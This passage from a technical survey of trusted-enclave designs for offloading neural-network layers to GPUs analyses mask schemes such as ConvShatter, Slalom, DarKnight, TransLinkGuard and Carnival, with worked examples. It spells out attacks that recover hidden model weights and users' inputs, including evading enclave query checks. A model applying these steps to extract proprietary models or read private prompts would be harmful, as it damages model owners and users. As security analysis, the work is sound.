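ConvShatter, the scheme in the January 2026 MirageNet paper, also tries to defeat similarity matching without GroupCover's costs. Zheng and colleagues write each kernel Wᵢ as a combination of a few shared kernels P₁ to P_K plus a remainder Bᵢ:

Wᵢ = Σ cₖPₖ + Bᵢ.

The coefficients cₖ are secret and the same for every kernel in the layer. The GPU gets the remainders, the shared kernels and some decoys (random kernels whose outputs the enclave ignores), all in shuffled order. ConvShatter also shuffles the input channels within every kernel, which doesn't change the result as long as the enclave shuffles the input's channels the same way.

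At run time the enclave sends x + m, where m is the mask. The GPU applies every kernel it holds. The enclave multiplies the outputs of the shared kernels by their coefficients, adds them up once for the whole layer, and adds that sum to the output of each remainder. By linearity, the recombined output is

Conv(x + m, Bᵢ) + Σ cₖConv(x + m, Pₖ) = Conv(x + m, Wᵢ) = Conv(x, Wᵢ) + Conv(m, Wᵢ).

The correction is therefore Conv(m, Wᵢ), the original kernel applied to the mask. In terms of the kernels on the GPU, this equals Conv(m, Bᵢ) + Σ cₖConv(m, Pₖ).

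This example again uses the kernels (2, −1) and (1, 3), with one shared kernel (4, 2) and the coefficient 0.5. The enclave adds the mask (10, 7) to the input (3, 5) and sends the GPU the sum, (13, 12).

| Kernel on the GPU | Weights | GPU's answer |
|---|---|---|
| First remainder | (0, −2) | −24 |
| Second remainder | (−1, 2) | 11 |
| Shared kernel | (4, 2) | 76 |
| Decoy | (3, −5) | −21 |

The enclave discards −21 and adds half of 76 to each remainder's answer, which gives 14 and 49. It then subtracts the corrections, 13 and 31, to get the true outputs, 1 and 18.

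Zheng and colleagues' printed inference algorithm subtracts only the remainder's part of the correction. In the example, that part is −14 for the first kernel and 4 for the second, so the algorithm would return 28 and 45. Both are too high by 27, the shared kernel's response to the mask times that kernel's coefficient. This error is separate from the algorithm's use of a new mask with an old correction. The algorithm also never shuffles the input channels to match the kernels. It reorders the output channels instead, which can't repair the result. The printed algorithms must differ from the code behind the paper's accuracy results, so they aren't a reliable basis for implementing ConvShatter.

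The shared coefficients also weaken the disguise. Every remainder is an original kernel minus the same sum, so subtracting one remainder from another cancels the sum: Bᵢ − Bⱼ = Wᵢ − Wⱼ. In the example, both differences are (1, −4). Shuffling the channels reorders all the kernels in a layer identically, so it doesn't change the distance between any two of them. An attacker could match the distances between kernels on the GPU to those in the public model to identify each kernel. Subtracting a few remainders from their matching public kernels would then give a good estimate of the hidden sum. Decoys would slow the search, but they don't change the distances between the real remainders. Neither the MirageNet paper nor *Hiding Directions* tests this attack on ConvShatter. The weakness is close to the one that defeated ArrowCloak, and here the amount added doesn't even vary from kernel to kernel.

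Separate coefficients for each kernel would remove this shortcut. Zheng and colleagues also describe that version, but they share the coefficients to save computation. Even with separate coefficients, everything they subtract would be a combination of the shared kernels (they recommend 4 to 16), all of which the GPU holds.

### How a defense can score below the black-box level

Zheng and colleagues tested AlexNet, ResNet18, ResNet50 and VGG16 on three sets of small images: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. Their attacker knows the scheme, has the public model and up to 10% of the training data, and tries to undo the disguise before training a copy. They report the copy's accuracy relative to a black-box attacker's, averaged over the tasks:

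| Defense | Stolen model's accuracy relative to black-box |
|---|---|
| None | 2.60 |
| Hiding only the largest weights | 2.44 |
| SOTER | 2.25 |
| ShadowNet | 1.95 |
| GroupCover | 1.14 |
| ConvShatter | 0.56 |

ConvShatter's score of 0.56 means that the attacker started from the disguised weights and did worse than an attacker who started with no weights. It doesn't mean that ConvShatter protects a model better than keeping the whole model in the enclave, because an attacker can always ignore the GPU's weights and carry out the black-box attack, which scores 1 by definition.

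Wang and colleagues saw the same effect. Training directly from disguised weights scored between 0.62 and 0.68 against all five schemes they tested, and ArrowMatch then raised every score to at least 1.64. So the score of 0.56 shows that one attack failed against ConvShatter, but it is little evidence of how a better attack would perform. An auditor should treat any score below 1 as 1.

*LoRO* (Xiong et al., 2025), which disguises weights with low-rank masks, reports 0.94. *Phantom* (Bai, Chowdhuryy et al., 2025) reports that its protected models are about as accurate as random guessing when used without authorization. Neither result is an upper limit on what an attacker could achieve.

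Scores from different papers aren't comparable either. An unprotected model scored 1.70 in Wang and colleagues' tests and 2.60 in Zheng and colleagues', because the ratio depends on the tasks and on how accurate the black-box attacker is. For example, on a two-class task where that attacker is right 55% of the time, no copy can score above 1.82.

The MirageNet paper is also visibly unfinished. Its abstract gives an overhead reduction of 16%, followed by the instruction "replace with the concrete value or percentage". An editing note in Chinese follows the security results. The closing sections call the system "Camouflage", and the throughput table covers only AlexNet. One table rates GroupCover's security as low, although GroupCover comes second in the paper's own test. The 0.56 may still be correct, but it isn't a good enough reason to choose ConvShatter until there is a finished paper and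 code to check.

### The case against protecting only part of a model

Some designs disguise or shield only the weights that seem most important and leave the rest on the GPU in plain form. *TEESlice* argues against this. It reviews schemes published between 2018 and 2023 and sorts them by what they protect: the deep layers, the shallow layers, the middle layers, the largest weights or the non-linear steps. It then attacks one scheme of each kind using public models.

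The stolen copies were 3.85 to 4.56 times as accurate as the black-box attacker's, compared with 4.57 times for an unprotected model. Membership inference reached 1.16 to 1.36 times the black-box level, compared with 1.37 times for an unprotected model. Shielding more of the model helped in some cases, but the right amount varied by model and dataset, and finding it required running the attacks on each combination.

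TEESlice's designers blame the order of the steps. In all these schemes, the company trains the whole model on private data before deciding what to hide. By then, what the model has learned from that data may be spread over all its weights, so that no small subset contains it. The same objection could be raised to Zheng and colleagues' suggestion in ConvShatter that protecting 25% to 33% of the layers is typically enough.

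TEESlice splits the model before training rather than after. The model's owner takes a public model as a fixed backbone, attaches small private slices, trains only the slices, and then prunes them for as long as accuracy stays within a set limit. The slices stay in the enclave, and the backbone runs on the GPU undisguised. Anyone can download the backbone, so an attacker learns nothing new by matching the GPU's weights to a public model. TEESlice reports the same level of protection as keeping the whole model in the enclave, with about a tenth of the computation and no statistically significant loss of accuracy.

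The activations that pass between the slices and the backbone still need masks. The method also requires training, so it can't protect a finished model as it stands.

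## Producing a fresh mask and correction for every use

Generating a mask r takes little compute, but computing its correction, rW, takes exactly as many multiplications as xW, the product that the enclave offloads. The GPU can't compute rW, because its operator would see r and could subtract it from the masked input to read the activation. In a design like Slalom, something other than the local GPU therefore has to do every offloaded layer's full arithmetic once per input.

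### What the offline phase costs

Slalom's enclave produces the masks and corrections in the offline phase and stores the corrections outside its own memory. Tramèr and Boneh encrypt them with AES-GCM, which also attaches an authentication tag to each correction so the enclave can detect changes made by the operator. The tag should also cover the correction's layer and its position in the supply. Otherwise the operator could swap two valid corrections and corrupt the results.

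*Slalom at the Carnival* (Bruhns, Berndt and colleagues, 2024) pointed out that the two phases together take longer than running the whole network in the enclave. The GPU sits idle throughout the offline phase. In the paper's measurements, an Nvidia H100 multiplied matrices 1,000 to 5,000 times faster than an SGX enclave running 128 threads. At those speeds, the enclave needs 17 to 83 minutes to prepare the corrections for one second of GPU arithmetic.

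For VGG16, the offline and online phases together take roughly 6% longer than an ordinary run in the enclave. The offline phase repeats only the linear layers, which take about 98.5% of the time of an ordinary run. The online phase was 13 times faster than the enclave alone, so it adds almost 8%. An offline phase can also save some time that this total doesn't include. VGG16's fully connected layers hold 124 million of its 138 million weights, and an enclave with little memory has to reload them for every image. When preparing corrections, it can load a layer once and apply it to many masks.

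The rate the enclave can sustain matters more than the total. If it serves VGG16 requests at full speed for one minute, it uses up corrections that took almost 13 minutes to prepare. An enclave that does both jobs can therefore spend only about 7% of its time serving requests. Under a steady load, the operator would need enough enclave capacity to compute all the corrections, which is also enough to run the network without a GPU. The split would still shorten the wait for each answer, but it wouldn't raise throughput.

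Tramèr and Boneh present their two phases as suitable for data that arrives at irregular intervals and then needs fast processing. The design makes sense within that limit. For example, if a clinic sends its scans each afternoon, the enclave can prepare the masks and corrections overnight.

Their prototype doesn't show how well this works, because it never ran the offline phase in the enclave. Bruhns and colleagues found that the code computes the corrections outside the enclave, a step marked "obviously insecure" in a code comment. The published speed-ups cover only the online phase, so the shortcut doesn't invalidate them. But anyone who deployed the code unchanged would reveal the masks to the operator.

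*Amulet*, which protects models on users' devices, shrinks the offline phase by masking only the network's input, with a new one-time pad for each run. Only the first linear layer then needs a correction for the pad, and in VGG16 that layer accounts for about 0.6% of the multiplications. Secret matrices disguise the rest of the network. Amulet can mask this little because a device's owner already knows the input. In the cloud, only the secret matrices would protect the later activations.

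### How much storage the corrections need

Each number that a linear layer produces needs its own correction. VGG16's linear layers produce 13.6 million numbers per image, so one image uses 54 MB of corrections at 4 bytes each. At 10 images per second, the enclave reads 544 MB of corrections per second, and a 16 GB supply lasts about 29 seconds.

| Network | Linear-layer outputs per run | Corrections per run | Runs from 16 GB |
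|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 5.0 million | 20 MB | 800 |
| ResNet-50 | 10.4 million | 42 MB | 384 |
| VGG16 | 13.6 million | 54 MB | 294 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 100-token prompt and 200-token answer | About 232 million | About 930 MB | 17 |

The Llama row leaves out the down projection, as SpliTEE does. The other six projections in each of the 28 blocks produce 24,576 numbers per token, so the corrections for all the blocks take 2.75 MB per token. Each token of the answer also needs 0.5 MB for the final projection, which scores every token in the vocabulary. The length of an answer isn't known in advance, but the enclave can store corrections in single-token sets and use a new set for each token.

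Slalom's 24-bit field elements fit in 3 bytes, so with tight packing, 16 GB would last 39 seconds instead of 29. Even without this packing, one terabyte on disk would last about half an hour, provided the disk can keep up with the reads. Tramèr and Boneh suggest a fast solid-state drive for this reason.

Regenerating masks from a seed also saves space. If Slalom stored its masks, each VGG16 image would need another 36 MB. SpliTEE does store its masks. Batan Arachchige and colleagues keep each mask with its correction in a "noise bank", and the enclave uses each entry once. The masks add about 1 MB per token to Llama's 2.75 MB if projections with the same input share a mask.

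Offloading the down projection as well, in double precision, would add about 2.5 MB per token to the noise bank and make it two-thirds larger. The addition is this large because the down projection's input has 8,192 numbers instead of 3,072. Masks make up most of the increase, so a bank that stored only a seed and the corrections would grow by 0.7 MB per token, but the enclave would then have to regenerate the Gaussian noise from the seed while the user waits.

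### How large a pool to keep

A pool of corrections has to cover the difference between what a burst of requests uses and what the enclave can replace in the meantime. Suppose requests arrive at a rate of *a* per second during a burst, the enclave prepares *b* sets of corrections per second while it is also serving them, and the longest burst lasts T seconds. If *a* is greater than *b*, the pool must start with at least

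N = (a − b) · T

sets. With s bytes per set, that takes N · s bytes of storage. After the burst, the enclave needs N/c seconds to refill the pool, where c is the rate at which it prepares new sets minus the rate at which requests still arrive. If the next burst comes sooner, the pool starts it partly empty.

For example, suppose VGG16 requests arrive at 10 per second for a minute and the enclave can replace one set per second. The pool needs 9 × 60 = 540 sets, or 29 GB. If no more requests arrive, the enclave takes nine minutes to refill it.

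The number of requests in a burst varies around its average. If requests arrive independently, the standard deviation is √(aT), here about 24. Adding four standard deviations brings the pool to 638 sets, or 35 GB, and leaves a chance of a few in 100,000 that such a burst will empty it. This margin covers random fluctuation but not a burst that is longer or busier than planned.

Bruhns and colleagues warn that Slalom slows down considerably when its supply of masks and corrections runs out, because it must stop and start another offline phase. They add that the enclave must know in the offline phase how many inputs to prepare for, and that its memory size is fixed before it starts. Virtual-machine enclaves ease the memory problem. A builder can also reduce the slowdown by having the enclave run the network by itself whenever the supply is empty. Users then wait as long as they would without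 a GPU, and no mask is used twice.

### What happens without a pool

Saini and colleagues measured the overhead of computing corrections on demand. They protected Llama 3 8B in the style of TransLinkGuard, which masks the input to one matrix in each layer, the down projection. That matrix has 14,336 × 4,096 weights and takes up about 224 MB when stored as 32-bit integers.

Computing a correction took over 70 milliseconds per layer, so each token needed more than two seconds across the model's 32 layers. The table compares this with using a static basis, a small set of stored masks and corrections that the enclave combines into new ones. Saini and colleagues show that using a static basis is insecure.

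| Measurement | Corrections on demand | Static basis |
|---|---|---|
| Time to the first token, 128-token prompt | 187 seconds | 3.61 seconds |
| Tokens per second, batch of 8 | 0.5 | 18.6 |

The enclave code ran in a single thread on a server with SGX, so a better implementation would be faster. Larger models would be slower. For the 405-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1, Saini and colleagues estimate almost one second per layer and up to 32 seconds per token. The 32-second estimate appears to assume 32 layers again, but this model has 126, so a token would take about two minutes.

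These times are a good reason not to compute corrections on demand. A simpler reason is that, with the same number of multiplications, the enclave could apply the weights directly to the activation and get the result without a mask or a GPU. The 187 seconds are therefore roughly the time needed to keep the down projection in the enclave.

Saini and colleagues conclude that the computation needed to produce corrections on demand pushes designers toward a static basis. They don't consider a pool of corrections that the enclave prepares in advance and uses only once each. For their Llama model, such a pool would need 4,096 numbers per layer and token, or about 0.5 MB per token for all 32 layers. At 70 milliseconds per correction, an enclave that worked for eight hours overnight could prepare corrections for almost 13,000 tokens, which would take up 6.7 GB. Prompts and answers both draw on this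 supply, so it would suit someone who asks a few dozen short questions a day but not someone who summarizes long documents. This estimate covers only one matrix per layer, and a design that masks every projection would need several times as much correction data.

### Corrections from the model's provider

The enclave doesn't have to compute the corrections if someone else can be trusted with the masks. In the edge setting, the company that made the model is a natural candidate because it already knows the weights, it has fast GPUs, and the device's owner is the only adversary. Before shipping the model, the company can choose a seed, compute the corrections in its data center, and encrypt them for the device's enclave. After attestation, it sends the enclave the seed and the decryption key.

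This requires no new trust for the weights, but it does require a little for the user's data. The company knows the masks, so it could read the user's activations if it also obtained the traffic between the enclave and the GPU. That traffic normally stays on the device, but an app that uploaded it in a crash report would expose the user's data to the company.

The device has to download more corrections when its supply runs low. For Llama 3 8B with only the down projection masked, 1 GB of corrections covers about 1,900 tokens. That is a lot of data for a phone, though a server on a customer's premises might manage it. Each device also needs its own seed, because two devices with the same seed would apply the same masks to different activations.

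This doesn't work in the cloud setting when the provider also operates the server, because the provider mustn't learn the masks.

### Corrections from a second party

A cloud user can instead rely on two organizations that don't share what they know. One runs the enclave and the GPU, and sees only masked activations. The other receives the seed, computes the corrections on its own GPUs and sends them to the enclave, so it knows the masks but never sees the masked activations. Neither organization can read the user's data alone, but they can read all of it if they collude.

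In *Accelerating 2PC-based ML with Limited Trusted Hardware*, Nawaz, Gulati and colleagues built Otak on this kind of trust, although its protocol differs from Slalom's. Otak runs on two servers in separate administrative domains, and the prototype used Microsoft Azure and Amazon AWS. The model's owner and the user each split their data into two random-looking shares and give one to each server. Before every inference, the servers generate correlated randomness, which is a set of random values with a known relation to one another, much like a mask and its correction. They then use it to compute on the shares without seeing the data.

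Otak uses enclaves only in this preparatory phase and runs fewer than 1,300 lines of code in them. In its full version, each server uses enclaves from three different vendors, so that breaking one vendor's product doesn't reveal the secret keys the enclaves generate. Slalom relies on a single enclave, so it lacks this protection. However, Otak's users must trust the two cloud providers not to collude, and its security definitions assume that both follow the protocol.

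Otak still has to prepare new randomness for every inference, and using a second party only moves that work to faster hardware. In a Slalom-style system, the corrections would also have to cross a network, which would take 4.4 gigabits per second for 10 VGG16 images per second. The second party would also need a copy of the weights, which the model's owner may not want to share.

### Mixing several inputs, as in DarKnight

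*DarKnight* avoids precomputed corrections. The enclave mixes several inputs with one random array, sends each mixture to a different GPU, and solves a small set of linear equations to separate the results. The GPUs compute the random array's effect as they process the mixtures, and none of them sees the array by itself.

For K inputs x₁ to x_K and a random array r, the enclave makes K + 1 mixtures, each a linear combination of all the inputs and r with secret coefficients. Each GPU multiplies a mixture by the layer's weights W. Because the layer is linear, the result is the same combination of x₁W to x_KW and rW. The enclave then has K + 1 equations in K + 1 unknowns, so it can solve for every unknown. It keeps x₁W to x_KW and discards rW.

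This example uses two inputs, 3 and 5, the random number 40, and a layer that multiplies by 2, with all arithmetic modulo 97. The coefficients are small to keep the example readable.

| GPU | Mixture | Value sent | GPU's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | x₁ + x₂ + r | 48 | 96 |
| Second | x₁ + 2x₂ + r | 53 | 9 |
| Third | 2x₁ + x₂ + r | 51 | 5 |

Subtracting the first answer from the second gives 9 − 96 = −87, which is 10 modulo 97, the correct result for the input 5. Subtracting the first from the third gives 6, the correct result for 3.

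The GPUs do K + 1 multiplications by the weights for every K inputs, so the extra work is 1/K, or 25% for four inputs. The enclave does more work than in Slalom, where it only adds and subtracts. With four inputs, mixing and separating take about 125 million multiplications per VGG16 image, less than 1% of the roughly 15.5 billion in the whole network. The method doesn't need the weights in advance, so it also works for training, which Slalom's precomputation can't support. DarKnight reports an average speed-up of 6.5 times.

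The first version of DarKnight, from 2020, allowed a small leak of information. The later version works modulo 2²⁵ − 39 and draws r uniformly, so each mixture by itself is masked as if by a one-time pad, provided it contains some of r. The proof's assumption that the coefficients of the random arrays form a matrix of full rank isn't quite enough to ensure this. With one random array, the coefficients 1, 1 and 0 meet that assumption, but the third GPU would receive a mixture with no randomness. Random coefficients will rarely include a zero, and an implementation can exclude it.

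A larger limitation is that the masks protect the inputs only if the GPUs don't compare what they receive. In the example, anyone who sees the first two mixtures can subtract 48 from 53 and get the second input, 5. The enclave can protect against M colluding GPUs by adding M random arrays instead of one. For K inputs, it then needs K + M GPUs, plus one more to check the results. Protecting four inputs against two colluding GPUs therefore takes seven GPUs, including the one for checking.

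No number of random arrays protects the inputs if one operator can read the memory of all the GPUs, as Slalom assumes its operator can. Even if the coefficients are secret, an operator who holds all the mixtures can test whether a guessed input is in the batch, because every original input is some combination of the mixtures and a wrong guess almost never is. DarKnight acknowledges that it has no proof of privacy when all the GPUs collude. It assumes that attackers have compromised some of a cloud provider's machines but not the provider as a whole, and suggests renting GPUs in different regions or from different companies.

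With four inputs per batch, DarKnight moves about 25% more data than Slalom. If the GPUs were spread across several machines, much of that data would have to cross a network after every layer.

The enclave also has to wait until it has enough inputs to mix. DarKnight typically combines four to eight images, a number limited by the enclave's memory. When traffic is light, either the first user waits for others or the enclave sends a smaller batch, which takes more arithmetic per input. A single input sent alone needs two GPUs and twice the arithmetic.

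## Avoiding repeated and predictable masks

Computing the correction for each mask takes a lot of computation, so designers may want to reuse a mask or build many masks from a few stored ones. Either shortcut can expose the activations, even if each masked array looks random by itself.

### One mask used more than once

When two arrays share a mask, subtracting one from the other leaves the difference between the activations, as with the video frames earlier.

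The operator can detect a repeated mask by comparing all the masked arrays it has stored. Slalom's field has about 16.8 million elements, but an activation of 10 is encoded as only 2,560. Two arrays that share a mask therefore differ by small numbers at every position, while two arrays with independent masks differ by numbers scattered over the whole field.

With more repeats, the operator can find the mask. ReLU turns many activations into zero, and zero plus a mask is the mask. Suppose an activation is 0, 12, 0, 5 and 0 in five runs and the enclave always adds 40. The GPU receives 40, 52, 40, 45 and 40. The most common value, 40, is the mask, and subtracting it reveals the activation in all five runs. On a phone, the owner can get the first layer's mask from a single run, because they know the input and can subtract it.

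### Masks built from a static basis

A static basis avoids exact repeats. The enclave stores K masks, n₁ to n_K, with their corrections. For each use it draws fresh random coefficients αᵢ and computes

m = Σ αᵢnᵢ and mW = Σ αᵢ(nᵢW).

Because multiplication by W is linear, the second sum is the correction for the first, and the enclave doesn't have to multiply anything by W. With ten stored masks, Saini and colleagues reduced the time for a correction in Llama 3 8B from 70 milliseconds per layer to 0.23. The stored masks and corrections took only 0.7 MB per layer.

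The coefficients are new each time, but the masks all lie in the same small space. If the enclave stores only the mask (1, 2, 3), every mask it makes has the form (α, 2α, 3α), so twice the first entry minus the second is always zero. For example, if the activations are (5, 20, 7) and α = 40, working modulo 97, the mask is (40, 80, 23) and the GPU receives (45, 3, 30). Twice 45 minus 3 is 87, which equals −10 modulo 97, and twice 5 minus 20 is also −10. The mask cancels, so the operator learns the exact value of this combination of activations modulo 97. The mask also cancels in three times the first entry minus the third.

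Storing K independent masks of d numbers each leaves d − K independent combinations of the activations exposed. The input to the down projection in Llama 3 8B has 14,336 numbers, so ten stored masks leave 14,326 combinations exposed.

Saini and colleagues attack this design only in the edge setting, but the design is also unsafe in the cloud. An operator that knows the model can pose as a customer, submit inputs, and subtract the activations it expects from the masked ones. A few such runs reveal the space that contains all the masks. The only unknown part of another customer's mask is then its K coefficients. Activations are small compared with the prime, so the operator can recognize the right coefficients because subtracting the resulting mask leaves small numbers everywhere. Finding them is a Learning with Errors problem, and ten unknowns are far too few to make it hard.

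### Recovering the weights of a hidden model

Saini and colleagues tested the edge attack on a system modeled on TransLinkGuard, in which the enclave masks an array, shuffles it with a secret permutation, and sends it to the GPU. The attacker wants the permutation because it also unlocks the weights. To find it, they need to choose the arrays that the enclave masks. They can do this because they own the device and so control the GPU, which computes those arrays.

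The attacker first sends the enclave an array of zeros K times, plus once or twice more for safety. Each reply contains only a shuffled mask. From these replies, the attacker works out which combinations of entries equal zero for every shuffled mask, and uses them as a filter. The attacker then sends one array for each position, with a 1 in that position and zeros elsewhere. The filter removes the mask from each reply, and what remains shows where the shuffle moved the 1.

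Suppose the secret permutation moves the first entry of the stored mask (1, 2, 3) to the end, so that shuffled masks are multiples of (2, 3, 1). With α = 40, an array of zeros comes back as (80, 23, 40). The attacker divides by the last entry modulo 97 to get (2, 3, 1), and so learns that in every shuffled mask, the first entry minus twice the third and the second entry minus three times the third are both zero modulo 97.

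Now the attacker sends (1, 0, 0). With α = 17, the enclave adds (17, 34, 51), shuffles the sum and returns (34, 51, 18). The two combinations give −2 and −3. A 1 in the first position would have given 1 and 0, and a 1 in the second would have given 0 and 1. Only a 1 in the third position gives −2 and −3, so the shuffle moved the first entry to the end.

After recovering this permutation, the attacker puts the down projection's weights back in order. The attacker then uses the same procedure to recover the permutation that protects the next layer, and continues through the model.

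The attack always failed with fewer than K samples of the masks and always succeeded with K. The filter must cover all K directions to block the masks completely, because if even one is missing, almost every new mask has a random component that gets through and scrambles the result. Saini and colleagues worked modulo 2³¹ − 1, so the chance that K random samples fail to cover the space is about one in two billion. The attacker doesn't need to know K in advance, because they can collect samples until new ones stop adding directions.

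| Model | Numbers in the masked array | Queries per layer | Minutes per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 14,336 | 14,346 | 6.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 21,504 | 21,514 | 14.3 |
| Llama 3 70B | 28,672 | 28,682 | 25.4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 53,248 | 53,258 | 100.7 |

These times are for a single-threaded program attacking a simulation of the protocol with K = 10. At this rate, attacking all 32 layers of Llama 3 8B would take about 3.3 hours, and the 126 layers of the largest model almost nine days, plus some time for the smaller permutations between layers. The reconstructed Llama 3 8B scored 82.34% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the same as the original. It produced 240 tokens per second without the enclave, while the protected version produced 18.

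Saini and colleagues note that an enclave could watch for suspicious queries, such as repeated arrays of zeros, but that this wouldn't fix the underlying flaw. An attacker could also easily evade the check by sending the same ordinary activation K + 1 times and subtracting one reply from the others, which leaves only differences between masks. To find the permutation, they could add 1 to a single entry of that activation instead of sending an array of zeros with a single 1.

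### Why a larger basis only delays the attack

Storing more masks increases the number of samples the attacker needs by the same amount. Saini and colleagues found that the attack still succeeded every time and that its duration grew linearly with K. Memory also limits K. An enclave with 128 MB could store at most 56 masks per layer for Llama 3 8B, even if it used its memory for nothing else.

Servers have more memory for a larger basis, but above about 3,186 stored masks, combining the masks and their corrections takes more multiplications than computing a fresh correction. Combining K stored masks and corrections takes K × (14,336 + 4,096) multiplications, while computing a fresh correction takes 14,336 × 4,096. Even a basis of 3,186 masks would leave more than 11,000 combinations of the activations exposed.

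The enclave could instead combine a random subset of the stored masks each time. The results still lie in the same space, so the attacker only has to wait until every stored mask has appeared. In the extreme case, where the enclave picks one of ten stored masks and multiplies it by a random number, this takes 29 samples on average, which is negligible next to the 14,336 queries needed to find the permutation.

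Masks on weights fail in a similar way if they cover only a few directions. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, show that a low-rank mask leaves the weights intact in every direction outside its small space. The attack on ArrowCloak in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* exploits the same weakness. Changing the mask regularly can even help an attacker, because the weights underneath stay the same. Zhou and colleagues recover the low-rank part by combining several differently masked versions.

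An auditor can look for a static basis by sending a test enclave the same input many times and computing the rank of the differences between the masked arrays. If the rank stops growing at ten as samples are added, the enclave is combining ten stored masks. A test with 100 samples can't rule out a basis of 200, so the auditor still needs to read the code.

### Which published systems have a static basis

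Saini and colleagues call the static basis a mainstream pattern, but few of the designs they cite specify one for masking activations. They divide these designs into those that explicitly adopt a static basis and those that "would require such a design to scale efficiently".

The systems that explicitly adopt one are SOTER, TSQP and Tempo. SOTER and TSQP use it to make hidden test inputs meant to detect falsified GPU results, not to mask activations. *Tempo* (Xu and Fang, 2024), a system for training models on cloud GPUs, has no additive masks. It disguises inputs and weights with secret permutations and scaling numbers, and uses one key for all the batches that pass through a layer in an epoch (one pass through the training data).

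This is still key reuse, and it leaks information. Two batches with the same key are multiplied by the same number at each position. If that number is 5 where one batch has a 6 and the other has a 9, the masked entries are 30 and 45, and dividing one by the other cancels the 5 and reveals the ratio of the original entries. Zeros are also visible because scaling leaves them unchanged.

Saini and colleagues assume that a group of schemes including TransLinkGuard would need a static basis. *TransLinkGuard* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2024) specifies a random mask that gives a different masked array each time, even for the same input. The model's provider or the enclave computes the corrections offline. The paper reports that the enclave does less than 0.1% of the model's arithmetic, a figure that excludes this offline work. A TransLinkGuard deployment would resist the attack if it had a supply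 of single-use corrections, but not if it fell back on a static basis when the supply ran short.

The same group includes ShadowNet, GroupCover and TEESlice. *TEESlice* rules out reusing masks and requires one-time pads to be computed offline or remotely. The attack therefore breaks implementations that take the tempting shortcut of reusing masks, rather than the designs themselves, so an auditor has to check whether a particular product reuses them.

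### Carnival's secret sums of public masks

Carnival, the method that Bruhns and colleagues propose for speeding up Slalom's offline phase, takes a different approach. The GPU generates a set of random masks, s₁ to sₙ, and computes all their corrections. This can happen in the open because nothing in the set is secret. For each use, the enclave draws a secret key k of n random bits and adds up the masks whose bits are 1:

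r = Σ kᵢsᵢ and u = Σ kᵢ(sᵢW).

The enclave does only additions, and one set of masks can serve a practically unlimited number of runs. With 453 masks, a key would probably not repeat until about 2²²⁶ uses.

The security argument relies on the subset-sum problem. Given a list of numbers and the sum of some of them, it is hard to work out which ones were added if the list is long and the numbers are large. For a list of n numbers, the best attack that Bruhns and colleagues cite takes roughly 2^(0.283n) steps, so n must be at least 453 to reach the usual security level of 2¹²⁸ steps.

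They project that Carnival would be 2.2 to 11 times faster than Slalom's offline phase. They calculated this by dividing the GPU's speed advantage over the enclave in their matrix benchmark by 453, without running a network. The calculation seems to attribute the GPU's whole setup to one mask, although many masks share it. In regular use, the enclave's additions matter more. For VGG16, the enclave would do about 5.1 billion additions per image on average, a third of the number of multiplications that Slalom's offline phase needs. The public set would take up 41 GB at 4 bytes per number, and the enclave would have to read about half of it for every image.

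### Why Carnival fails for long arrays

The protocol, as Bruhns and colleagues published it, uses one key for a layer's whole input, and their security proof doesn't account for the input's length. Saini and colleagues cite Carnival without analyzing it. The attack below is derived from the published protocol and appears in neither paper.

Every mask is a sum of the 453 public masks, so it lies in a space of at most 453 dimensions. If the input has more than 453 entries, some linear combinations of the mask's entries are zero for every possible mask. The same happens with a static basis, but here the operator can find these combinations without collecting samples because the set is public.

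For example, suppose the public masks are (1, 2, 3) and (5, 1, 0). The first entry, minus five times the second, plus three times the third, is zero for both masks and therefore for their sum. If the input is (3, 5, 2) and the enclave adds both masks, the GPU receives (9, 8, 5). The same calculation gives −16 for both the masked array and the input. An operator that suspects the input is (3, 5, 4) would get −10 for that guess and know that it is wrong.

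With thousands of entries, a wrong guess has practically no chance of passing all such tests. This already violates Slalom's definition of privacy, and the result is much worse for language models. In Llama 3.2 3B, the input to the first projections has 3,072 numbers per token, so the operator can look up each token as if the input were unmasked and read the whole prompt.

If the operator knows any 453 entries of the input, it has 453 linear equations for the 453 bits of the key. With random public masks, it can almost always solve these equations without guessing and use the key to unmask the rest of the input. A black margin of 151 pixels in a color image provides enough known entries. Zero padding does too if the enclave adds it before masking, since a border one pixel wide around a 224 × 224 color image contains 2,700 known zeros. The operator can also check its assumption about the known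 entries, because a wrong assumption almost never produces a key made up entirely of zeros and ones.

Carnival's proof assumes that nobody can efficiently find the key from a mask, but ordinary linear algebra finds it when the mask has 453 or more entries. The figure of 453 comes from an attack on sums modulo a number of about 453 bits. Slalom's prime has 24 bits, so an array of only 19 entries contains about 453 bits.

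Using a separate key for every 19 entries would restore the intended difficulty but remove the benefit. Each group of entries would need its own sum of about 226 correction arrays, each as long as the layer's output, which would take about 12 times as many operations as computing the correction directly. An operator that knows nothing about the input faces a harder problem, with 453 unknown bits and small unknown activations, but that is a much weaker guarantee than a one-time pad. A builder should not use Carnival in this form to protect users' data.

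### ConvShatter's two algorithms

In Zheng and colleagues' published ConvShatter algorithms, the offline algorithm prepares corrections for one global mask, m, but the online algorithm adds a new mask, m′, to each input and still subtracts the stored corrections. This leaves an error of Conv(m′ − m, W), the convolution applied to the difference between the two masks. For example, with an undisguised kernel (2, −1), the global mask (10, 7) and the new mask (20, 1), the stored correction is 2·10 − 7 = 13. For the input (3, 5), the GPU receives (23, 6) and returns 40. Subtracting 13 gives 27, but the correct output is 1. The error of 26 comes from applying the kernel to the mask difference, (10, −6). The error would be zero for every new mask only if the kernel were zero.

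Since Zheng and colleagues report no loss of accuracy, their code must differ from the method as printed. It may use the global mask for every input, which would let the device's owner find that mask with a single subtraction. The offline algorithm also applies this mask to every layer, although input sizes differ between layers.

The code may instead keep a list of masks with matching corrections. The paper mentions fetching mask terms in advance, which would fit, but it gives no size for the list and no way to refill it. It also says precomputing the corrections "amortizes" the enclave's work, which suggests that each correction serves more than one input. Otherwise, the enclave may compute a new correction for every input, but then it would be doing the convolution it was supposed to offload.

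The online algorithm also has the GPU send the stored corrections to the enclave "if needed". The owner must not be able to read them, because someone who has a correction and the kernels that produced it can usually solve for the mask. The offline algorithm calls for secure storage, so Zheng and colleagues may intend to encrypt the corrections, but an auditor should check that they are encrypted.

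### Using each mask once

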